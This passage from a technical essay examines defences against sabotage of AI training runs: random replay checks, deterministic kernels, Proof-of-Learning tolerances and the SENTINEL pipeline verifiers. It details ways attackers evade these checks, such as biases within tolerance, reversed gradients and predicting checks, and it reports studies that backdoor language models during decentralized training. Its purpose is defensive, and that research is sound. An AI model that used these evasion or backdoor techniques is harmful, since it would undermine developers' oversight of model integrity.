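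In a run with 1,024 workers, one shadow replica adds about 0.1% to the total compute. If it picks its targets at random, it checks each worker about 1,600 times in a run as long as NVIDIA's. The target does its normal work and receives no signal that another machine is repeating it. Tests outside the training run lack this advantage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a suite of deterministic test workloads for finding faulty machines. Such a suite can expose ordinary defects, but a malicious circuit that waits for a trigger could pass it.

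The comparison has to use the gradient that the worker being checked sent. Otherwise, a compromised worker could compute the correct gradient, report its fingerprint, and send a biased gradient into the all-reduce. In a butterfly all-reduce, the workers that receive the raw pieces of the gradient could compute the fingerprints.

Some training runs already hold several complete copies of the model, which a developer can compare. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training this way on up to 6,144 GPUs. Each copy has its own full optimizer state, split among its GPUs, so every piece has a duplicate in the other copies. Poolside periodically computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes, and checks that the copies match.

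Poolside found one machine whose corrupted arithmetic raised the gradient norm to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs. The hash checks also revealed software errors, including one in which a checkpointing program left one copy's optimizer with 64-bit settings while the others used 32-bit ones, and that copy's weights slowly drifted from the rest. However, the hashes still match if a worker's gradient is wrong before averaging, because every copy applies the same average.

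Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that immediately replays a whole training step when the step produces "suspicious metrics". The replay is deterministic, and the system compares checksums of intermediate results on each device to find the source of the problem. Google replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, revealed real hardware corruption. The system identifies chips with intermittent errors within minutes, whereas finding a faulty machine used to take many hours.

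The report doesn't specify the metrics, but a bias that kept them all normal would not trigger a replay. A replay on the same chips would also repeat a constant error. A developer could address both problems by repeating randomly chosen steps on other machines. About 4.5% of the steps Google computed were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, so checking another 0.1% at random would add little computation.

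### Why a repeated error is easy to catch

Suppose a developer checks a random share q of each worker's steps, and every check is exact. An attacker who corrupts c steps escapes detection with probability

(1 − q)^c.

| Corrupted steps | Chance of escape if 0.1% of steps are checked | Chance of escape if 0.01% of steps are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |
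| 10,000 | 0.005% | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

A single corrupted step almost always escapes detection, but checking at the higher rate almost always catches an error that continues for 10,000 steps. Making the bias smaller doesn't help an attacker, because the chance of detection doesn't depend on the size of the error. Spreading the corrupted steps across several compromised chips doesn't help either, because c is the total number of corrupted steps on all of them.

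If the developer checks a random 0.1% of steps, an attacker who wants an even chance of escaping detection has to stop after about 690 corrupted steps. NVIDIA's run had 1.66 million steps, so the error at each of those 690 steps would have to be about 2,400 times as large to move the weights as far as a bias lasting the whole run. Gradient clipping and alarms for sudden changes handle large errors much better than small ones, so they complement random checks well.

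Random checks are weak against attacks that can damage a model within a few steps. *SENTINEL* (2026) rejects them for this reason, but it concerns training in which untrusted machines pass a model's intermediate results to one another. By contrast, when gradients are averaged across 1,024 workers, one worker has much less influence on a single step.

The attacker also must not be able to predict the checks. If the training program chose which gradients to check using a random seed from its own configuration, a compromised kernel might work out the same choices and compute those gradients correctly. The developer can prevent this by choosing only after the workers have sent their gradients.

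### Why honest machines disagree

An exact check requires two honest machines to produce identical bits, but computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) give the example of adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in FP32 and then rounding the sum to FP16. The result is 23.390625 in that order, but 23.375 if the last two numbers are swapped.

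Different types of GPU divide a calculation among different numbers of processing units, which changes the order of the additions. Differences in memory speed can also change the order. A new version of a kernel may divide the work differently, even on the same chip. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU, but running it on another type produced a different model, even with the same data order, random seed and software version.

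Exact checks are practical when the original and the repeat use the same deterministic kernels on the same type of chip. Google's first Gemini models ran on what *Gemini* (2023) calls fully deterministic infrastructure, which helped engineers trace faults. The Muon optimizer has more steps where the order of operations can vary than AdamW does, and Poolside had to fix several sources of variation in it by forcing the kernels involved to use deterministic algorithms.

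### What a tolerance lets through

If exact agreement isn't possible, the developer has to decide how large a difference to accept. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, is the best-known scheme with such a tolerance. It was originally designed to let someone prove they had trained a model instead of stealing it. The trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights every k steps, along with a record of the data and settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the next checkpoint. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that this verifies only that the next checkpoint is plausible.

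One limit that Jia and colleagues suggest is the average size of a few training updates. If checkpoints are 100 steps apart, a bias equal to 1% of a typical update at each step would add up to one whole update between checkpoints, and could pass. The verifier starts each test from the trainer's saved weights, which already contain the earlier bias, so every test could succeed while the total error kept growing.

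The verifier saves time by checking only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because honest updates tend to be small and forgeries are more likely to be among the large ones. This works poorly against a sustained bias, which barely changes the size of an update. An attacker who knew the rule could also tamper only when updates were small.

Fang, Jia and colleagues, several of whom helped design the original scheme, show in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that a forger can influence which updates the verifier checks, and can create false proofs with a fraction of the computation earlier forgeries needed. Their forger wants to claim someone else's finished model rather than bias a training run, but both attacks can exploit the verifier's error tolerance. They conclude that nobody can set this tolerance optimally without a better understanding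 of how small numerical differences affect training.

They also find that the direction of each update, and not just its size, helps to describe these differences. Direction is useful against a sustained bias too. Suppose honest rounding makes two gradients for the same batch differ by e per parameter, with no preferred direction, and the developer averages the signed differences over many checks. A bias of B equals the remaining noise after (e/B)² checks. If e is 0.01s and B is 0.001s, that takes 100 checks. At one check per thousand steps, this is 100,000 steps, a tenth of what a running sum of the worker's gradients would need. (The value of e is only an illustration.)

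Rounding errors can be biased in one direction, as they were in flash attention, so a nonzero average doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the run. A developer would presumably want to know about such a bias anyway.

### Getting identical bits from different chips

Two methods are meant to remove the need for a tolerance even when the machines differ. In the first, by Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer computes in a higher precision than the model needs, such as FP64 for an FP32 model, and rounds the result of each layer. Results from different GPUs usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually makes them identical. Rounding fails to do this when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, because one GPU then rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded numbers near a boundary, and the auditor follows that record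 where needed.

They tested this on three types of Nvidia GPU with an image classifier and a GPT-2 model of 117 million parameters. The auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. The auditor needed to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, but the trainer could not know in advance which ones, so it had to record many more. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

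The size of the records would be a problem in a large run. For GPT-2, they took 18 MB per step of only 512 tokens. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run used about 6 million tokens per step. At the same rate per token, the records would take about 210 GB per step even for a model as small as GPT-2. Every worker would have to keep them at every step, since it couldn't know when a check would come. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

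A dishonest trainer that knew which GPU the auditor would use could also exploit the records by choosing roundings near the boundaries to favor a particular outcome. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to insert an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer can manipulate so few roundings and must follow the agreed procedure for everything else. They say more research is needed to fully understand what such manipulation could achieve.

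*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) instead fixes the order of the additions. Its library, RepOps, divides a matrix multiplication among many processing units but adds up the products for each entry of the result in a set order. Every chip that follows the same floating-point standard then produces the same bits.

Verde uses this to settle disputes between companies that claim to have run the same training job. It first compares hashes of their saved checkpoints to find the interval in which they began to disagree. The companies repeat that interval with more frequent checkpoints until they narrow the disagreement to a single step. They then compare hashes for each operation within the step, and a referee repeats only the first operation on which they differ. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. With 20 checkpoints at each level,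 the companies repeat less than 6% of the training to resolve a dispute. A developer could use the same procedure to trace a failed check to one operation on one chip.

The fixed order slows training. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer than with Nvidia's optimized software on an A100 GPU, and 374% longer on a T4, which has much less memory. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on a larger A100. The slowdown would last throughout training, because an exact check requires the original calculation to use the fixed order too. RepOps also supports only FP32 and a single GPU. A large run would need fixed orders for BF16 and for the additions in all-reduce, which Arun and colleagues have not built.

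Cryptographic proofs of correct training would avoid repeating the work, but they are far slower. One system takes 22 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, while the method of Srivastava and colleagues trains and audits a step in about six seconds on a similar task.

### Repeating parts of a finished run

A developer may also want to check a run after it ends, perhaps with outside auditors. *Securing AI infrastructure to prevent backdoors and sabotage* (The Substrate, 2026), from the newsletter of the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes re-running parts of deterministic training as an integrity check. Banerjee and Aarne also call deterministic runs that others can audit a promising direction. A company can verify a finished model by comparing its hash with a stored one, but weights change at every training step, so training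 has no fixed hash to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

They also warn that saving everything at every step would probably create a storage bottleneck. The weights and Adam's two running averages for a 12-billion-parameter model take about 144 gigabytes in FP32. Saving them at all 1.66 million steps of NVIDIA's run would take about 240 petabytes. If training is deterministic, the developer can save them every thousand steps, which takes about 240 terabytes, and recompute anything in between.

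Regular checkpoints make random checks less effective. Suppose auditors repeat a random 0.1% of the thousand-step blocks between checkpoints. A worker that corrupts 10,000 steps in a row affects about ten blocks, so it escapes detection 99% of the time. If the developer instead saved the state at a random 0.1% of steps and auditors repeated only those steps, storage and computing needs would be about the same, but the worker would escape only 0.005% of the time. The developer would need to take these snapshots after the workers had sent their gradients, or a compromised chip could compute correctly whenever it detected one.

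### Errors that every worker shares

If the repeated computation uses the same kernels on the same type of chip, it can reproduce the same error, and none of these methods will detect it. DRACO's groups would vote unanimously for the wrong gradient, and Verde would have no dispute to settle. Arun and colleagues warn that their method needs companies whose faults are unlikely to be related, as they could be if the companies used the same datacenter.

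A check can catch a shared error only if it uses different software, different hardware or both. The easiest option is to rebuild the kernels from source code on a clean machine. If the new build performs the same operations in the same order, its results should match exactly, and any difference suggests that someone altered the installed version. But a rebuild also reproduces any malicious instructions in the source code, so finding those requires kernels that someone else wrote separately. Finding a malicious circuit in a chip's design requires a different type of chip.

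| What repeats the calculation | Exact match expected? | Errors it can reveal | Errors it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kernels, another chip of the same type | Yes, if the kernels are deterministic | A bad chip, or a kernel altered on one machine | Anything shared by all workers |
| Kernels rebuilt from source, same type of chip | Yes, if the order of operations stays the same | Also a kernel altered after it was built | Malicious source code or chip design |
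| Separately written kernels, another type of chip | Only if both follow the same fixed order | Also malicious source code or chip design | Flaws in a shared method, and biases within any tolerance |
| A slower calculation in higher precision | No | Also biased rounding, if the developer averages signed differences | Biases too small for the number of checks |

Separately written kernels usually give slightly different results because they tend to add numbers in different orders. Two teams could avoid this by writing kernels for different chips from one specification that fixes the order, as RepOps does, and their results should then agree in every bit. An error that recurs wherever one team's kernel runs would show up the first time an affected calculation is checked. If the specified method itself caused the bias, as in flash attention, both kernels would still agree, so the developer would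 also need to compare their results with a higher-precision calculation.

Without a fixed order, the developer can still average signed differences. This makes a shared error easier to find than an isolated one because every worker provides evidence of it. If the shared bias is again 0.001s and rounding differences are 0.01s, a shadow replica with its own kernels could check one worker per step. The bias would equal the noise left in the average after 100 steps and would be five times that noise after 2,500. By then, the bias in the weights would be about 1.6 times the accumulated gradient noise, but a run as long as NVIDIA's would have barely begun.

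A shadow replica also tests the kernels on the run's own data and current weights, the conditions that exposed the large errors in FlashAttention-3.

The checking machines should also get their software separately from the training cluster. If the shadow replica installed its kernels from the same server as the cluster, an intruder who controlled that server could corrupt both calculations, much as fast16 did by spreading across a network.

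## SENTINEL: monitoring the signals between pipeline stages

When a model is too large for one chip, developers often use pipeline parallelism, which splits the model's layers across several chips. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. In the forward pass, the first stage processes a batch and sends its results, called activations, to the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. In the backward pass, the stages send activation gradients in the opposite direction. These measure how the loss would change if each activation changed, and each stage uses the ones it receives to compute the gradients of its own weights. Large runs usually use several copies of the pipeline, each on different data, and the machines that hold the same stage average their weight gradients by all-reduce.

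If one machine sends slightly wrong activations, all the later stages in its pipeline compute from them, and the gradients returned to the earlier stages are wrong too. A wrong activation gradient affects only the earlier stages. In both cases, the error affects the work of healthy machines before any averaging.

Averaging also dilutes the error less. Suppose 1,024 accelerators form 64 pipelines of 16 stages. Each pipeline acts as a single worker, so the all-reduce divides a compromised accelerator's error by 64 instead of 1,024.

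*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) explains why defenses from federated learning don't transfer easily to pipelines. A stage receives activations from only one predecessor, so it has nothing to compare them with. Activations also vary more with the data than gradients do, and a defense has to inspect an exchange at every stage boundary. The paper proposes repeating each stage's computation, which catches every attack but halves training speed. Researchers at Pluralis Research, which works on training across machines that belong to strangers, designed *SENTINEL* to avoid that slowdown.

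### How the verifiers work

The system places trusted machines, called verifiers, between the stages, and all signals pass through them. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations, and another of the activation gradients:

m(t) = β · m(t−1) + (1 − β) · (average signal from the stage at step t).

The decay rate β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients in the main test. The verifiers then measure how far each machine's signal lies from the running average in four ways: the average absolute difference between entries, the squared distance after rescaling both signals to the same mean and spread, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the difference between the two distributions of values, estimated from random projections. No single measure was enough. In a test with mixed attacks, training ended at a loss of 8.88 when the verifiers compared only signs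 and 3.83 when they used all four.

The thresholds adapt during training. From the distances of the last 100 steps, the verifier finds the median and the width of the range that contains the middle half. It flags a signal if

|distance − median| ≥ k · (width of the middle half),

where k starts at 1.5 for activations and 3 for gradients in the main test, and the system adjusts it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Five flags exclude a machine, and a deviation about a hundred times over the threshold excludes it immediately. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one flag. After a flag, the verifier sends the running average of the gradients back through the affected pipeline, so that training can continue.

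Worker momentum and running sums accumulate each worker's own deviations. SENTINEL's running average instead describes the stage, and its only record of an individual machine is that machine's number of flags. A bias too small to cause a flag at one step can therefore continue for 100,000 steps without causing one.

In the main test's settings, the verifiers never flag a distance within 15% of the median for activations, or within 5% for gradients. If honest values are normally distributed around the running average, and one machine adds a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation, its average absolute difference rises by only 0.5%. A bias in the gradients would have to reach about 0.3 standard deviations before this measure could flag it.

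The system also leaves the all-reduce unchecked. A compromised accelerator could send correct activations and activation gradients to its neighbors, then add a bias to its own weight gradient. The researchers therefore recommend combining their method with robust aggregation. When they replaced plain averaging with Krum or Bulyan under mixed attacks, the final loss rose from 3.83 to 3.87 or 3.88. None of those attacks targeted the all-reduce, so the test shows that the robust rules slightly raise the loss, but not whether they protect against such an attack.

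### What the verifiers caught

The main test trained a Llama-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters for 5,000 steps. Each of its 16 layers formed a pipeline stage, and eight copies of the pipeline ran on 128 machines. Every machine was honest for the first 1,000 steps. Two of the eight machines at each stage then turned malicious at various times, except at the first stage and the last two, where every machine stayed honest. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

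| Signal | What the malicious machines did | Share caught | Average steps until exclusion | Final loss with verifiers | Final loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Sent random values | 100% | 6 | 3.83 | 7.78 |
| Activations | Flipped 1% of signs | 100% | 6 | 3.83 | 4.67 |
| Activations | Added random noise | 92% | 15 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients | Sent random values | 100% | 1 | 3.82 | 9.60 |
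| Gradients | Sent noise in roughly the normal range | 75–79% | 102–230 | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Gradients | Reversed every sign | 0% | Never | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients | Flipped 30% of signs | 0% | Never | 3.94 | 3.93 |
| Gradients | Flipped 1% of signs | 0% | Never | 3.99 | 3.98 |

The verifiers caught most attacks on activations almost as soon as the five-flag rule allowed. They did much worse with gradients. On another dataset, OpenWebText, they flagged a few machines for flipping signs, but only after more than 1,500 steps on average, and most of the machines they excluded were honest.

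The reversed gradients probably escaped detection because the running average was close to zero. Activation gradients point in different directions for different data, so they largely cancel in an average. If the average is zero, the signal (3, −1) and its reverse (−3, 1) are equally far from it. The verifiers would then detect nothing unusual, although the error is twice as large as the correct signal.

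In the main test, the attack called "bias addition" adds fresh random noise at each step, which makes it closer to gradient noise than to a sustained bias. The researchers tried a constant version only in an experiment where the machines also compressed their signals. The verifiers caught every machine that added a constant to its gradients and three-quarters of those that added one to their activations. The paper doesn't give the size of the constant, so it's hard to tell how small a bias the verifiers could detect. In the same experiment, the verifiers caught none of the machines that added random noise to activations, and that run ended with the highest loss, 4.32, compared with about 4.25 in the best runs.

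### An attacker who knows the method, and larger models

The researchers also tested SENTINEL against attackers who knew how the verifiers worked. These attackers kept their own copy of the running average, shifted it toward a fixed target, added noise to disguise the shift, and sent the result. The verifiers caught all of them, and the final loss was 3.84 for attacks on activations and 3.82 for attacks on gradients.

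This attack resembles a sustained bias because it always pushes toward the same target. But without verifiers it raised the loss to 7.78, about as much as sending random activations did. Although the attackers knew the detection method, they made no real attempt to stay below its threshold. A patient attacker would use a much weaker push, and the paper reports results for only one strength.

Results in larger runs were mixed:

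- **256 machines, 0.6 billion parameters.** The verifiers caught only 26% of the machines that added noise to activations. The loss was 3.98, compared with about 3.90 for attacks they caught completely.
- **64 machines, 1.2 billion parameters.** They never caught added noise. It raised the loss from 3.72 to 3.74 when it was in the activations and to 3.81 when it was in the gradients.
- **176 machines, 4 billion parameters.** Against mixed attacks on activations, they caught 69% of the malicious machines. The loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

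The largest model trained on only about 500 million tokens, or one for every eight parameters, so this was more a test of scale than of a full training run. In the longest test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 steps with one machine attacking at a time, and its loss stayed within about 0.01 of normal on three datasets. A smaller GPT-style model's loss ended 0.10 above normal on one of them. Even 30,000 steps is under 2% of the length of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run.

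### Whether undetected attacks are harmless

The paper claims that machines that escape detection have a negligible effect on training. Its evidence is a plot of more than 75 attack setups, in which the verifiers usually caught the most destructive attacks, and a theorem that bounds the damage in proportion to the detection threshold.

The main test's figures make "negligible" hard to accept. Undetected attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17. The upper figure is nearly as large as the 0.2 gap between the failed FlashAttention-3 run and its reference, and developers would want to fix a fault that raised the loss this much. Flipping 1% of the gradient signs also did more harm than reversing all of them, and the paper doesn't explain why. The full reversal may have done limited harm partly because six of the eight machines at each stage were honest, so the average gradient often still pointed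 the right way.

The theorem has a more basic problem. It first shows that a change of size ε can alter the verifier's distance by at most L · (1 + γ) · ε, where L measures how strongly the distance responds to a change and γ is the share of malicious machines at the stage. A change therefore goes unnoticed if

ε ≤ τ / (L · (1 + γ)),

where τ is the threshold. The proof then uses this as the largest change that can go unnoticed, but that doesn't follow. It shows that small changes escape detection, whereas the conclusion requires that changes that escape detection are small. The reversed gradients are a counterexample from the paper's own experiments, because they were large and never caused a flag.

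If the bound on ε did hold, the rest of the proof would give a limit ζ on the error in the averaged weight gradient, equal to the bound times γ and a factor for how much the later stages amplify an error. Training would then reach a region where the average squared length of the true gradient is at most a noise term plus a term proportional to ζ². Like Ajalloeian and Stich's result for a bounded bias, this limits how steep the loss can be where training ends up, but not how far the weights can drift in flat directions.

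A normal loss also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an ordinary validation set is unlikely to contain the trigger. The paper lists backdoors as a separate threat and tests only for disruption of training, so its results can't show that undetected changes are harmless in general.

### Backdoors in decentralized training

Two later studies give reasons to doubt that claim. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. The attacker controlled one middle stage of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model during fine-tuning and saw neither the text that entered the model nor the text it produced. The attack barely changed the validation loss. With the trigger, the finished model answered 94% of harmful requests, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. After further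 safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time.

The attacker altered the stage's own weights a little at a time. When the researchers instead made the whole change at the start, safety training removed it. This is some evidence that a gradual change can last longer than a sudden one, although it comes from one small model.

The attack also required preparation that would be hard to do from a compromised chip. The attacker had the original model, knew which layers it would control, and worked out the change in advance. Ersoy and colleagues tested no defenses. Their setup appears to have used only one pipeline, so a verifier would have had no honest machine at the same stage to compare with. Running several pipelines might not help if the machines divide the optimizer state among themselves, because one machine could then send altered weights to every copy of its stage,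 and all the copies would produce the same altered activations.

In the second study, *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) wanted organizations that take part in federated fine-tuning to be able to prove later that a model had learned from their data. Their watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the training text. Strong robust aggregation removed most earlier watermarks, so the researchers shaped the updates to stay close to those of other participants while pushing consistently in one direction. This watermark survived the aggregation. When 3.3% of the data carried it, a test on the finished model gave a result that chance would produce about 2% of the time. At 13.3%, that probability fell to about 5 in 100 billion.

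The watermark is harmless, but it shows that updates can pass a strong filter and still leave a chosen, measurable trace in a language model. Huang and colleagues created it with training text and careful optimization, and a faulty multiplication provides neither. A non-exhaustive search found no study in which an attacker implanted a backdoor only by adding a small constant error to the signals between stages.

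If the statistics of an update can't rule out a backdoor, a developer can test the model's behavior. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who exchanged small sets of trained weights without a central server. One participant's backdoor made the model refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Without a defense, the backdoor spread to the attacker's neighbors and worked 48% to 63% of the time on average. It stayed almost invisible for the first twelve rounds, and then its success rate climbed quickly.

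Their defense, CHORUS, prompts the weights a participant receives and checks how they respond to examples of refusals. Neighbors share their findings and vote on some of them. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to at most 2.2%, and CHORUS rejected no more than 4.7% of honest contributions. A detector based on the signs and directions of updates rejected over a third of honest contributions and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. CHORUS only tests for hidden refusals, so a defender would need other tests for other behaviors.

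Open training projects already rely on simpler checks. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how participants who didn't have to trust one another trained a 72-billion-parameter model. A validator scores contributions mainly by how much each one reduces the loss on small batches of data, and scales them so that an unusually large one can't dominate. This catches participants who contribute nothing useful, but an update with a small bias could still score well if it lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, participants may exchange generated answers instead of gradients, and *Hail to the Thief* (2025) shows that malicious answers alone can corrupt training. Its defenses stopped up to 100% of most attacks, but not answers made very long to waste other participants' time.

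### Which assumptions hold in a datacenter

The verifiers need an honest warm-up to learn what signals are normal. In open training, the organizer can run the first thousand steps on its own machines before strangers join. When a developer trains on its own hardware, a compromised accelerator or kernel would probably be present from the first step, and its bias would become part of the baseline. To prevent this, the developer would have to run the warm-up on machines whose hardware and software had been checked separately. SENTINEL also assumes that the first and last layers run on honest machines, which is similarly difficult to ensure because a developer doesn't know in advance which chips to trust.

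An honest majority at each stage is easier to achieve if only a few chips are bad. With p stages and d copies of each, the researchers prove that random assignment gives every stage an honest majority with probability at least 1 − q if the number of bad machines is at most

dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/q)).

The formula allows 266 bad machines out of 1,024 for 64 copies of 16 stages and a probability of 99%. It gives a negative number for the eight copies in the main test, so it guarantees nothing there, even though three bad machines could never form a majority of eight.

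A compromised kernel breaks this assumption at every stage. If the verifiers flag more than half the machines at a stage, they treat the change as a natural shift in training, cancel the flags and let the running average adapt. An error that began on every machine at once could set off all the alarms, and the system would then cancel them and adapt to the error. A datacenter developer should keep and investigate these alarms, especially if they follow a software update.

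Trusted verifiers suit a datacenter in one respect, because the developer owns all the machines and can keep the verifiers' software separate. They are also cheap. SENTINEL estimates that each verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a training machine. But this estimate assumes a network in which CPUs already relay every signal between stages. In a datacenter, accelerators usually send activations directly to one another over fast links. If each token has 5,000 activations in BF16, a step of 6 million tokens sends about 60 GB of activations across every stage boundary, and as much again in gradients. Passing all of it through CPUs could slow training considerably, so a developer would probably have to copy a random sample of the signals and check it separately.
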